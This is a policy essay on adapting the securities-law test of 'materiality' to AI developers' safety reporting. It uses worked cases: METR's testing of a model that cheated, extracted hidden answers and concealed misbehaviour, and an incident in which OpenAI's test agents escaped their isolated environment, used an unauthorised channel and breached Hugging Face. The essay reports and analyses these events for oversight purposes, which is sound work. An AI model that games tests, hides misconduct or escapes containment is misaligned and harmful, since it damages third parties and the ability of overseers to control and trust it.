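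But those arguments support adding a trigger based on events, not making it the only one. "Major" sounds like a higher threshold than "material", and "as deemed necessary" lets the developer decide whether it has been met. Regular reports matter most when that decision is wrong. Under the cyber rule, a company that decides an attack is immaterial must still describe its cyber risks in its next annual report, and misleading investors there is illegal. Microsoft's proposal would have removed the nearest AI equivalent of that annual report. Microsoft also wanted to replace the draft's broad access for outside evaluators with more flexible arrangements, such as rewards for reporting flaws, so fewer people would have been able to notice a mistake.

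Samwald and colleagues kept the six-monthly Model Report updates in the final Code but allowed exceptions, including one for models that have not changed. The exceptions address much of Microsoft's objection to repetitive paperwork. They also leave more to the developer's judgment than the schedule suggests.

### What would carry over to AI

Item 1.05's deadline starts only when the company decides that an incident is material, which makes it the rule's most dangerous feature for an AI policy to copy. Anthropic's 30-day limit for analysing riskier models in internal use has the same weakness, because the 30 days never begin if the company never determines that a model is riskier. The EU Code's "reasonable grounds" test is less vulnerable to this, because an outsider can argue that the grounds existed even if the developer decided otherwise.

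Mistakes about materiality would also be harder to discover in AI than in cybersecurity. Hackers often publish what they steal or demand money for it, and companies may have to notify the people whose data they lost, so an attack that a company wrongly judged immaterial has a fair chance of becoming public. But a worrying test result may exist only in an AI developer's internal records, and if the feared accident never happens, outsiders may never have reason to ask about it.

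A developer can report to a regulator in confidence, so the banks' worry about helping attackers need not apply. Confidential reporting would also give developers less reason to report many minor incidents to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. An unnecessary reassessment mainly takes up staff time, which is Microsoft's point, and a short preliminary check could limit that.

A developer could supply the missing list of dismissed incidents with fairly little effort. It could record each finding that someone responsible for safety had raised as possibly material, add a sentence or two on why the developer did or did not reopen the assessment, and include the record in its next confidential report. A regulator could then see whether the developer had dismissed two findings out of fifty or all fifty. The SEC can't tell what share of incidents companies dismissed from 29 filings under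 one item and 50 under another.

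## How would an adapted test decide actual AI cases?

A developer can apply the adapted test, with its reasonable risk decision-maker in place of the investor, by answering five questions in order:

1. Which claim in the safety argument does the information bear on?
2. What did the developer already know about that claim?
3. How far does the information change the probability that the claim is true?
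4. How much harm would follow if the claim were false, and could anyone undo it?
5. Could the information change a safeguard or a decision about deployment?

If a worrying discovery bears on none of the claims in the developer's argument, the argument often has a gap, and the developer should add the missing claim before going on to the other questions. The last question is about what a reasonable decision-maker could do, rather than what the developer intends, because otherwise a company determined to release its model whatever happened could call everything immaterial.

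### A filter that fails once in a thousand attempts

Suppose a developer has released a model with a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. In its safety argument, the developer claims that the filter fails at most once in 1,000 attempts. The developer is 95 percent confident of this, and thinks that if the claim is wrong, the filter fails about once in 100 attempts. Outside testers then make 200 new attempts, and one gets through.

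The first two answers are already there: the claim is the failure rate, and the existing knowledge is the 95 percent confidence. The third answer comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if the alternative is true)

A confidence of 95 percent means odds of 95 to 5, or 19. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the claim as a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000. The chance of exactly one failure in 200 attempts is then:

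200 × 0.001 × 0.999^199 ≈ 0.164

If the filter really fails once in 100 attempts, the chance is:

200 × 0.01 × 0.99^199 ≈ 0.271

The new odds are 19 × 0.164 ÷ 0.271, or about 11.5, so the developer's confidence falls to 11.5 ÷ 12.5, or about 92 percent.

Now suppose three attempts get through. There are 1,313,400 ways to pick three attempts out of 200, so the two chances are:

1,313,400 × 0.001³ × 0.999^197 ≈ 0.00108

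1,313,400 × 0.01³ × 0.99^197 ≈ 0.181

The new odds are 19 × 0.00108 ÷ 0.181, or about 0.11, and confidence falls to about 10 percent.

The results differ so much because each failure divides the odds by ten, while each blocked attempt raises them by slightly less than 1 percent. With one failure, the 199 blocked attempts offset most of the drop, but with three failures, the other 197 fall far short of offsetting it.

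The answer also depends on how confident the developer was to begin with:

| Failures in 200 attempts | Starting at 80% | Starting at 95% | Starting at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 2 | 19% | 53% | 86% |
| 3 | 2% | 10% | 37% |

A developer could therefore protect its argument from unfavourable evidence by starting with very high confidence. One defence is to require the developer to show where that confidence came from. If it began with even odds between the two failure rates, it would need about 325 blocked attempts in a row to reach 95 percent, and about 508 to reach 99 percent. If a developer claims 99 percent after only 50 tests, most of that confidence comes from its starting assumption.

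The result also depends on which alternative failure rate the developer compares with its original claim. If it thinks the only other possibility is a rate of one in 500, three failures leave its confidence in the claim at 74 percent. If the alternative is one in 10, three failures raise its confidence above 99.9 percent, because a filter that failed that often would have failed about 20 times. But three failures fit neither the claimed rate of one in 1,000 nor the alternative of one in 10 well. At the claimed rate, three or more failures in 200 attempts would happen in only about one in 900 such tests, so the developer should look for a better alternative.

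The fourth question is about harm. The developer originally expected about 1.5 of every 1,000 attempts by would-be attackers to get through the filter. It should expect about 1.7 after one failure in the tests, and about 9 after three. An attacker who gets through is still far from having a weapon, but a sixfold increase in the number of people who get serious help is hard to dismiss when the result could be an epidemic.

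The remaining question is whether the failures would change the decision. After one failure, a reasonable decision-maker might order more tests but would probably keep the model on sale with the same filter. After three, they could well add a second filter or restrict who can use the model. Three failures are therefore material, while one probably isn't. Two should also be material, since they leave the developer only slightly more than 50% confident in a claim it had relied on.

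This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, so the developer has to look at how the filter failed before counting the failures. If the one successful tester found a wording that works every time, anyone who learns it can defeat the filter, and the 199 blocked attempts offer almost no reassurance. Three successes with the same wording count as one discovery.

### The biology trial

Safety arguments about biological weapons often include a claim about beginners, such as that the model would not greatly increase the number of untrained people who could make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested a similar claim in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from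 its genetic sequence. All could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

On the main outcome, completing three core tasks, 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have cut the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

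The result was news when it appeared in February 2026. Models had been outscoring experts on written biology tests, and a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of people without AI and 27 percent of people with it would finish the core tasks.

The null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, to a completion rate of about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have missed the difference about 64 percent of the time. If AI made no difference, the trial would have found no significant difference about 95 percent of the time, by the usual standard. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore end up about 60 percent confident that AI had no effect. The actual figures slightly favoured the group without AI, which would raise that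 confidence somewhat, but they don't prove that AI doesn't help.

Some of the detailed results point the other way. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. People who get further before failing might succeed with more time.

Whether a null result with such a wide interval is material depends on how large an increase the developer's safety argument allows. Suppose a developer argued in 2025 that its model needed no filter because even a threefold increase in beginners' success would be acceptable. The trial supports that argument quite well. If the developer could accept an increase of only 50 percent, the trial doesn't show whether the model is safe enough, because the interval extends well above 50 percent. For a developer that relies on a filter, the trial is probably immaterial,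 since the developer's argument didn't depend on the unfiltered model being useless.

The trial would matter more if a developer cited it as a reason to remove a filter, because the information could change that decision. But the evidence is too weak to justify removing one. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and their users have improved since the trial. They also gave participants the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find.

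A fixed threshold could require reassessment or not, depending on how it was written. A rule that required reassessment after any statistically significant increase in beginners' success would not be triggered by the trial, and the developer would be repeating the argument that Matrixx made and lost. A rule that required reassessment whenever a study could not rule out a doubling would be triggered by every small and inconclusive study, even for developers with good filters.

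The closest ground in the EU Code concerns evaluation methods. The trial suggests that written tests poorly predict what beginners can do in a laboratory, a problem with what the Code calls external validity. But those tests seem to have overstated the danger, so this finding hardly undermines a justification for accepting it. The same ground covers material improvements in state-of-the-art testing, whatever the new results. A developer whose justification rested entirely on written tests might therefore need to reassess it simply because a much better method now exists. The adapted test would be narrower, because a better method would matter only if its results could change the decision.

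The trial does not seem to have persuaded Anthropic to relax its protections. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its filters for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

### METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

The biology trial's measurement was imprecise, but everyone agreed on how to score it. In June, METR (2026) ran into a deeper problem when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

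METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but it also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

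None of the scoring rules is obviously right. A model that steals an answer has not shown whether it could have worked the answer out, so counting the theft as success exaggerates its skill at the task, and counting it as failure may understate that skill.

A developer's safety argument might be that the model cannot carry out AI research on its own because it can't reliably do tasks longer than a 40-hour working week. At 11.3 hours the claim looks true, though the interval extends to the limit. At 71 or 270 hours it looks false. The developer has learned little about whether the model is more dangerous than it thought, but it has lost most of its reason for believing that the model is safe. That loss is material under the adapted test, which depends on whether the argument still holds.

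METR made roughly this kind of argument in an earlier report. It judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on previous models, partly because it estimated the model's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes, in line with the trend. If the choice of scoring rule had changed that estimate by a factor of 24, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR would have lost one of its main reasons for the judgment.

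For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR avoided the problem by relying on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, so the failed measurement mattered much less to its own conclusion. But this substitute evidence is weaker in one respect, because the trend can't show whether a new model has departed from it, which is largely why people measure each new model.

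The cheating is also relevant to a different claim, that the model stays within the limits of its task. METR reported that the model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It found this somewhat reassuring because bad behaviour that is easy to see suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse, and it thought the model's abilities limited catastrophic risk more than its behaviour did. That was reasonable in June. But for any safety argument that depended on models respecting the boundaries of their test environments, the cheating was probably more important than the time horizon.

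A fixed threshold is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. A 40-hour limit would require the developer to reassess under two of the scoring rules but not the third, so the developer would also need to fix the scoring rule in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its thresholds on dangerous capabilities rather than hours. METR did not believe the model had reached the highest threshold for AI self-improvement, so the failed measurement triggered nothing under that framework.

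The EU Code fits this case badly. Samwald and colleagues distinguish external validity (whether test results indicate behaviour elsewhere) from internal validity (whether the test itself was sound). Cheating damages internal validity first, but the listed ground for an update mentions only external validity. A developer would have to rely on the broader wording about developments that suggest the assessment is "materially inaccurate". A new model needs a full Model Report in any case, so this would matter mainly for older models whose reports used the same tasks. Their developers should at least check how much those models cheated.

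OpenAI did tighten its monitoring of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol that summer, but it attributed the change to later events.

### The Hugging Face breach

About two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been internally testing its models' hacking abilities, with fewer safeguards than it applies to released products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, shared information through an unauthorised channel, and looked for ways to cheat on the tests. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, although GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

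The breach was plainly material once OpenAI knew about it. It is harder to say when the information first became material, because OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the unauthorised channel and found instances of forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and allowed testing to resume, but the leaders of that response did not know about the channel. The agents had rebuilt the channel by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI did not link the break-in to its agents until 20 July.

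The five questions can be applied to what the team saw in May. The relevant claim is that an isolated test environment contains a model even when other safeguards are off. OpenAI already believed this because it had tested the environment. The observation made the claim much less likely, since a model that was supposed to have no internet access had reached the internet. If the claim was false, other companies and their customers could suffer, and nobody can take back stolen data. OpenAI also had an obvious safeguard to add, because it already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

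On those answers, the information was material in late May.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Calling those signs material could be hindsight, since a single instance of unexpected internet access might have looked like an ordinary bug at the time. But nobody needed to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to see that the environment had failed at its one purpose. By early July the evidence was stronger, because the outage and the exposed credentials pointed to the same weakness. Each event might have seemed manageable by itself, but the SEC's staff tell companies to add up small errors before dismissing them.

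According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. Most of what the public knows about May therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

The breach also made OpenAI's monitoring of its internal deployments less reassuring than METR had found it in June. METR was not wrong about those deployments, but the monitoring did not cover the tests where the problem began.

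### The training pause as evidence

In the Texas Gulf Sulphur case, judges treated the insiders' share purchases as evidence that the drill core was important. OpenAI's response to its breach is similar evidence that the breach was important. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run. It estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts put the computing cost of the investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million. A company would be unlikely to accept such costs and delays over something it considered trivial.

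The pause is imperfect evidence because OpenAI also attributed it to the possibility that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's framework. OpenAI also announced the pause after weeks of bad publicity, when it had good reason to look responsible, whereas the Texas Gulf insiders bought their shares quietly.

A more telling step came earlier, immediately after the incident, when OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It did this before it had concluded anything about Astra, clearly to contain the danger.

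OpenAI's inaction in May and early July does not show that the warnings were immaterial. People's actions show how important they consider a fact only if they know about it, and the leaders who allowed testing to resume did not know about the agents' channel.

### Was the breach material for other developers?

Other developers had to ask whether their own test environments relied on the same assumption. Before July, they could reasonably have thought that a well-built isolated environment would contain the agents tested in it. After OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, they knew that a leading company's environment had failed to do so. That news justifies at least a prompt check by a developer that tests similarly capable agents with reduced safeguards, but probably not by one whose models cannot run code or use tools. The technical report of 26 August gave developers enough detail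 to compare their controls with OpenAI's.

The EU Code is broader. Its grounds for updating a Model Report include incidents and near misses that involve a similar model, so a developer with a comparable model has grounds for an update even if its test environment is much stronger than OpenAI's. The events of May would arguably count as a near miss too, since the Code defines one as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The main model behind the breach was never meant for release, so it would have had no Model Report to update. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement therefore matters, because it connects the breach to a model outside the laboratory.

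A developer that waited for a model to cross a capability threshold would have had no reason to act in May or July, because the failure was in containment. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. Both announcements concerned a different model and came after the breach.

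A different fixed rule, requiring OpenAI to stop and investigate whenever a model gained forbidden internet access, would have worked much better. It would have applied in late May without any debate about importance. It would sometimes stop work over a harmless bug, but a short investigation does far less harm than what followed. The adapted test would have led to the same decision in May, but only if someone had thought to apply it.

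OpenAI has since adopted rules of this kind. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all tests that involve tools. When the most serious alerts go off, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Uncertainty therefore favours stopping, as it favours disclosure under the SEC's rule on known uncertainties. OpenAI also clarified who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run.

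OpenAI also changed its broader safety argument. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which the company published on 18 November, says the breach showed that it should not rely on isolation alone. It also says that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to proceed. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* links an October revision of the company's guidelines for model behaviour to scrutiny after the breach, but the timing alone does not show that the breach caused the revision.

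OpenAI's response to an incident in September shows that it had come to see forbidden internet access by a model as much more important than it had in May. On 20 September, a research model in training got past the network controls and gained limited access to the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. A similar discovery in late May had not reached the people in charge of the July response. By September the models were more capable and the public was watching, but the company also knew what a model with such access could go on to do.

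## Who would decide a dispute over materiality?

In securities law, a company makes the first judgment of materiality, but its auditor, a regulator and its investors can challenge that judgment, and a court can make the final decision. An AI developer also makes the first judgment, but far fewer people can challenge it. Under California's SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer for a penalty.

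### From the disclosure committee to the jury

When managers at a large American company are unsure whether an item is material, they usually take it to a disclosure committee, a group of senior staff such as the chief lawyer and the head of accounting. The SEC recommended these committees in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals. An outside auditor also checks the accounts and reports whether they are fair "in all material respects". The auditor sees the company's books and can refuse to approve the accounts, though the company pays the auditor's fees.

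SEC staff review company reports and write to the company about anything that looks wrong or incomplete. They sometimes ask why the company considered an error immaterial. They later publish these letters and the replies, so outsiders can see how the company defended its judgment. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the SEC can demand documents and sue.

Investors can sue even if the SEC does nothing. They start with public information, but if a judge lets the case proceed, they can obtain internal emails and question managers under oath.

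In the 1976 shareholder-voting case, the Supreme Court called materiality a mixed question of law and fact because it involves applying a legal standard to particular events. The justices thought jurors were especially suited to judging what a reasonable shareholder would infer from those events. A judge should decide alone only when reasonable people could not disagree. In practice, jurors rarely decide materiality because few of these suits go to trial. Judges make most of the decisions when they rule on which claims are too weak to continue.

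Courts publish their reasons, which is how the materiality test acquired its content. Shareholders, not the SEC, brought the Supreme Court cases about National's control of TSC, Basic's merger talks, Matrixx's cold remedy and Macquarie's silence. None of those cases had gone to trial when the justices ruled, but other companies still learned something from each ruling about what they had to disclose, because people with money at stake had argued the question in public.

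Courts in securities cases can also use the share price as a rough check on their judgment. If a company's shares fall when a hidden fact comes out, investors evidently cared about it. AI risk has no comparable check. When OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, no market price showed how much well-informed people had changed their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. A court would have to rely on expert witnesses, who would probably disagree.

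### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer the job of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If staff had disagreed in November 2026 about whether the policy required a new risk analysis in response to METR's study, this officer would have decided.

The officer also receives reports of noncompliance, which could discourage staff from reporting the officer's own mistakes. Anthropic partly deals with this by letting staff choose another recipient, an executive who does not report to the officer. For complaints about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

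Employees have unusually good evidence for such a complaint, because Anthropic promises to share each unredacted risk report with at least 200 of them. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees elect some of the directors, can each deem the public version significantly redacted. This design is sensible because a single dissenter among the four can make that finding.

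Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments, including those on the materiality of redactions, within 30 days. But the chief executive and the officer have the final decision. A separate yearly review by a third party covers procedure, not whether Anthropic judged the risks correctly. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

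At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The board's discretion has a legal limit that Anthropic's policy lacks. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. Under one of them, directors making safety and security decisions may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This holds real directors to a standard like that of the hypothetical disinterested reader in the adapted test. The rule is hard to enforce, however, because outsiders seldom learn what directors considered.

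### California's only plaintiff

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is one-millionth of a trillion-dollar developer's value. The Attorney General's main advantage is access to information. Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can go to him directly, and a developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years. Large developers also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

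The public sees little of this because the California Legislature exempted incident reports, employee reports and assessments of internal use from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General will publish yearly reports, but these will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review reports from developers but "may" review reports from the public. If the Attorney General concludes that a finding was immaterial, he does not have to explain why or disclose that he considered it.

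The question could reach a judge in one other way, through a lawsuit by an employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger. The employee may have to show reasonable cause to believe that the danger resulted from a "catastrophic risk", a term that SB 53 defines using the word "material". The first judicial reading of the word could therefore come from an employment dispute.

Any case about misleading statements would also have to deal with opinions, such as a developer's belief that its model's risks are acceptable. The US Supreme Court ruled on statements of opinion in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Justice Kagan wrote that a sincere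 opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong.

An opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never asked a lawyer or has ignored its lawyers' advice. A company does not have to mention every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's disagreement with six senior colleagues.

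By the same reasoning, a developer that calls its model's risks acceptable implies that it has looked into them properly. The statement would mislead if the developer had skipped the relevant tests, or if its own safety team had concluded the opposite. The statement would not easily qualify for SB 53's good-faith exemption in either case. A well-supported opinion that omits the dissent of one respected outside evaluator is harder to judge. Under *Omnicare*, whether it misleads would depend on whether readers would have expected to hear about the dissent. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that leaving the dissent out was reasonable.

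### The claim about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned the wording of a developer's own trigger. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity risk. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards against models that deceive their developer or sabotage safety research.

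The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, breaking both its framework and the law. OpenAI told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the system card had clarified it. On OpenAI's reading, a model needs the safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that internal experts agreed, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

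The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the best results in the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, who also objected to Anthropic's compliance framework, thought the wording was unambiguous.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. The model succeeded in 80 percent of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But a model can improve without reaching a threshold, and this one solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks and did about as well as earlier models at reproducing OpenAI engineers' work.

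The watchdog's best point is that if a developer can resolve an ambiguity in the same document that announces a release, it can choose whichever reading permits the release. The clarification was also arguably a "material modification" if it changed what a reader would reasonably have thought the framework required, and that would have started SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing a new version.

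The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced a finding since. Outsiders cannot tell whether it agreed with OpenAI, thought the breach too small to pursue or never examined it, so other developers have no guidance from the case on how to read their own similarly worded frameworks. A shareholder with an equivalent complaint about a financial report could have asked a judge to rule on it.

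### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has since sued OpenAI over a different matter. In August 2026 the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and 15 states demanded an explanation from the company. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated. Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, and Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

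The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those laws are easier to use here because neither requires a catastrophic risk. The unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" conduct, which can let a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes.

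Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. A company spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

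The case could produce a ruling on whether statements about AI safety were material, but the test would be whether they were material to consumers. Californian courts generally treat a statement to consumers as material if a reasonable person would consider it important in deciding on a transaction. Someone choosing a chatbot might care very little about how the company that makes it isolates its experiments, but people whose computers the experiments could reach would care a great deal. The nuisance claim suits those people better because it concerns harm to the community and does not require anyone to have bought anything.

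The requested penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, one defendant would owe $200,000. If the judge instead counted every Californian who had seen a misleading statement, the total could reach billions of dollars. The request for a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than either amount.

The investigation also shows how hard it can be to get the evidence. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The company says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, the official with the most power to challenge a developer's judgment still lacks a full list of the incidents the developer considered. In September OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing such incidents that favours transparency "even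 when significance is uncertain". Disclosure would then no longer depend on materiality, but the company can withdraw the promise.

### New York, Illinois and Brussels

New York's RAISE Act adds a specialised regulator, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee large developers and publish annual reports. The office could build knowledge that a prosecutor's staff lack, and its reports could explain how it interprets "material". The state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, but the Act does not let members of the public sue developers.

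Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. These audits will add more if the auditor examines whether a developer judged its evidence reasonably, rather than only whether it followed its written procedure. The voluntary accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

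The European AI Office has the broadest powers. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can alert it to a risk, and companies that build on a model can complain to it. The European Commission, of which the Office is part, can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

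If the two readers of Measure 7.6 had taken their disagreement about METR's study to an official body, they would have gone to the AI Office. The developer could have challenged a decision against it in the EU courts, which can also change the size of a fine. The courts' judgments are public, but the Office keeps much of what companies send it confidential, so if it accepted the developer's view, the critics might never learn why.

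| Rule | Who can challenge the developer or company | What they can see | Whether the reasons become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | SEC and investors | Internal records, once an investigation or lawsuit has advanced | Often, in court opinions and SEC letters |
| Anthropic's policy | Staff, board, trustees and outside reviewers | Full or nearly full risk reports | Outside reviewers' comments |
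| SB 53 | Attorney General | Employee reports, incident reports and records he obtains | Mainly if he sues |
| RAISE Act | State regulator and Attorney General | Developers' filings and incident reports | Annual reports, and court rulings if there is a lawsuit |
| EU AI Act | AI Office | Model Reports, other documents and the model itself | Mainly if a case reaches the courts |

### Guidance and advance rulings

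The easiest improvement would be binding guidance with examples. A regulator could write a list for AI like the one in the SEC staff's 1999 bulletin. The list might include a model gaining internet access it was not allowed to have, an outsider reproducing a way around the filters, and the discovery that a test in the safety argument was unsound. Developers would find it harder to dispute such cases, and critics could cite the rule.

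The list would go out of date quickly, and some developers would treat everything missing from it as immaterial. It would need frequent revision and a clear statement that it was incomplete. California already has a process that could handle part of the revision. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Legislators could add "material" to the terms the department reviews.

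A developer could ask for an advance ruling on a case the examples don't cover. Companies do something similar when they ask SEC staff for a no-action letter, which says the staff would not recommend enforcement on the facts described. Publishing the rulings, with dangerous details removed, would give other developers precedents without waiting for a violation.

The weakness of such a ruling is that it relies on the developer's description of the facts. A developer that leaves out an unfavorable test result could obtain official approval for a dangerous release. A ruling should therefore lapse if the description was incomplete or the facts change. The regulator would also need staff who could answer within days. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists",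 which suggests that his office had only recently begun to acquire that expertise.

### An expert panel

A standing panel could decide disputes that neither guidance nor a regulator's staff can settle. Its members would see the unredacted evidence, have no financial interest in the developer, and give written reasons. Anthropic's outside reviewers are already close to being such a panel, but would need the power to order a reassessment.

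A panel of several experts is better than one expert if their errors differ. Suppose each expert has a 70 percent chance of judging a finding correctly, independently of the others. A majority of five would then be right about 84 percent of the time. But if all five learned the same methods in the same few laboratories, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the panel might be little better than one expert. The panel's main drawback is that qualified people without ties to AI companies are scarce.

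Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed parts of this problem. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. These bodies would have a reason to be lenient if developers could choose among them. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and letting the public report their misconduct. Enrolment would help expose bad auditors, but developers could still pay the auditors who judge them. A regulator should choose the panel and charge developers for it.

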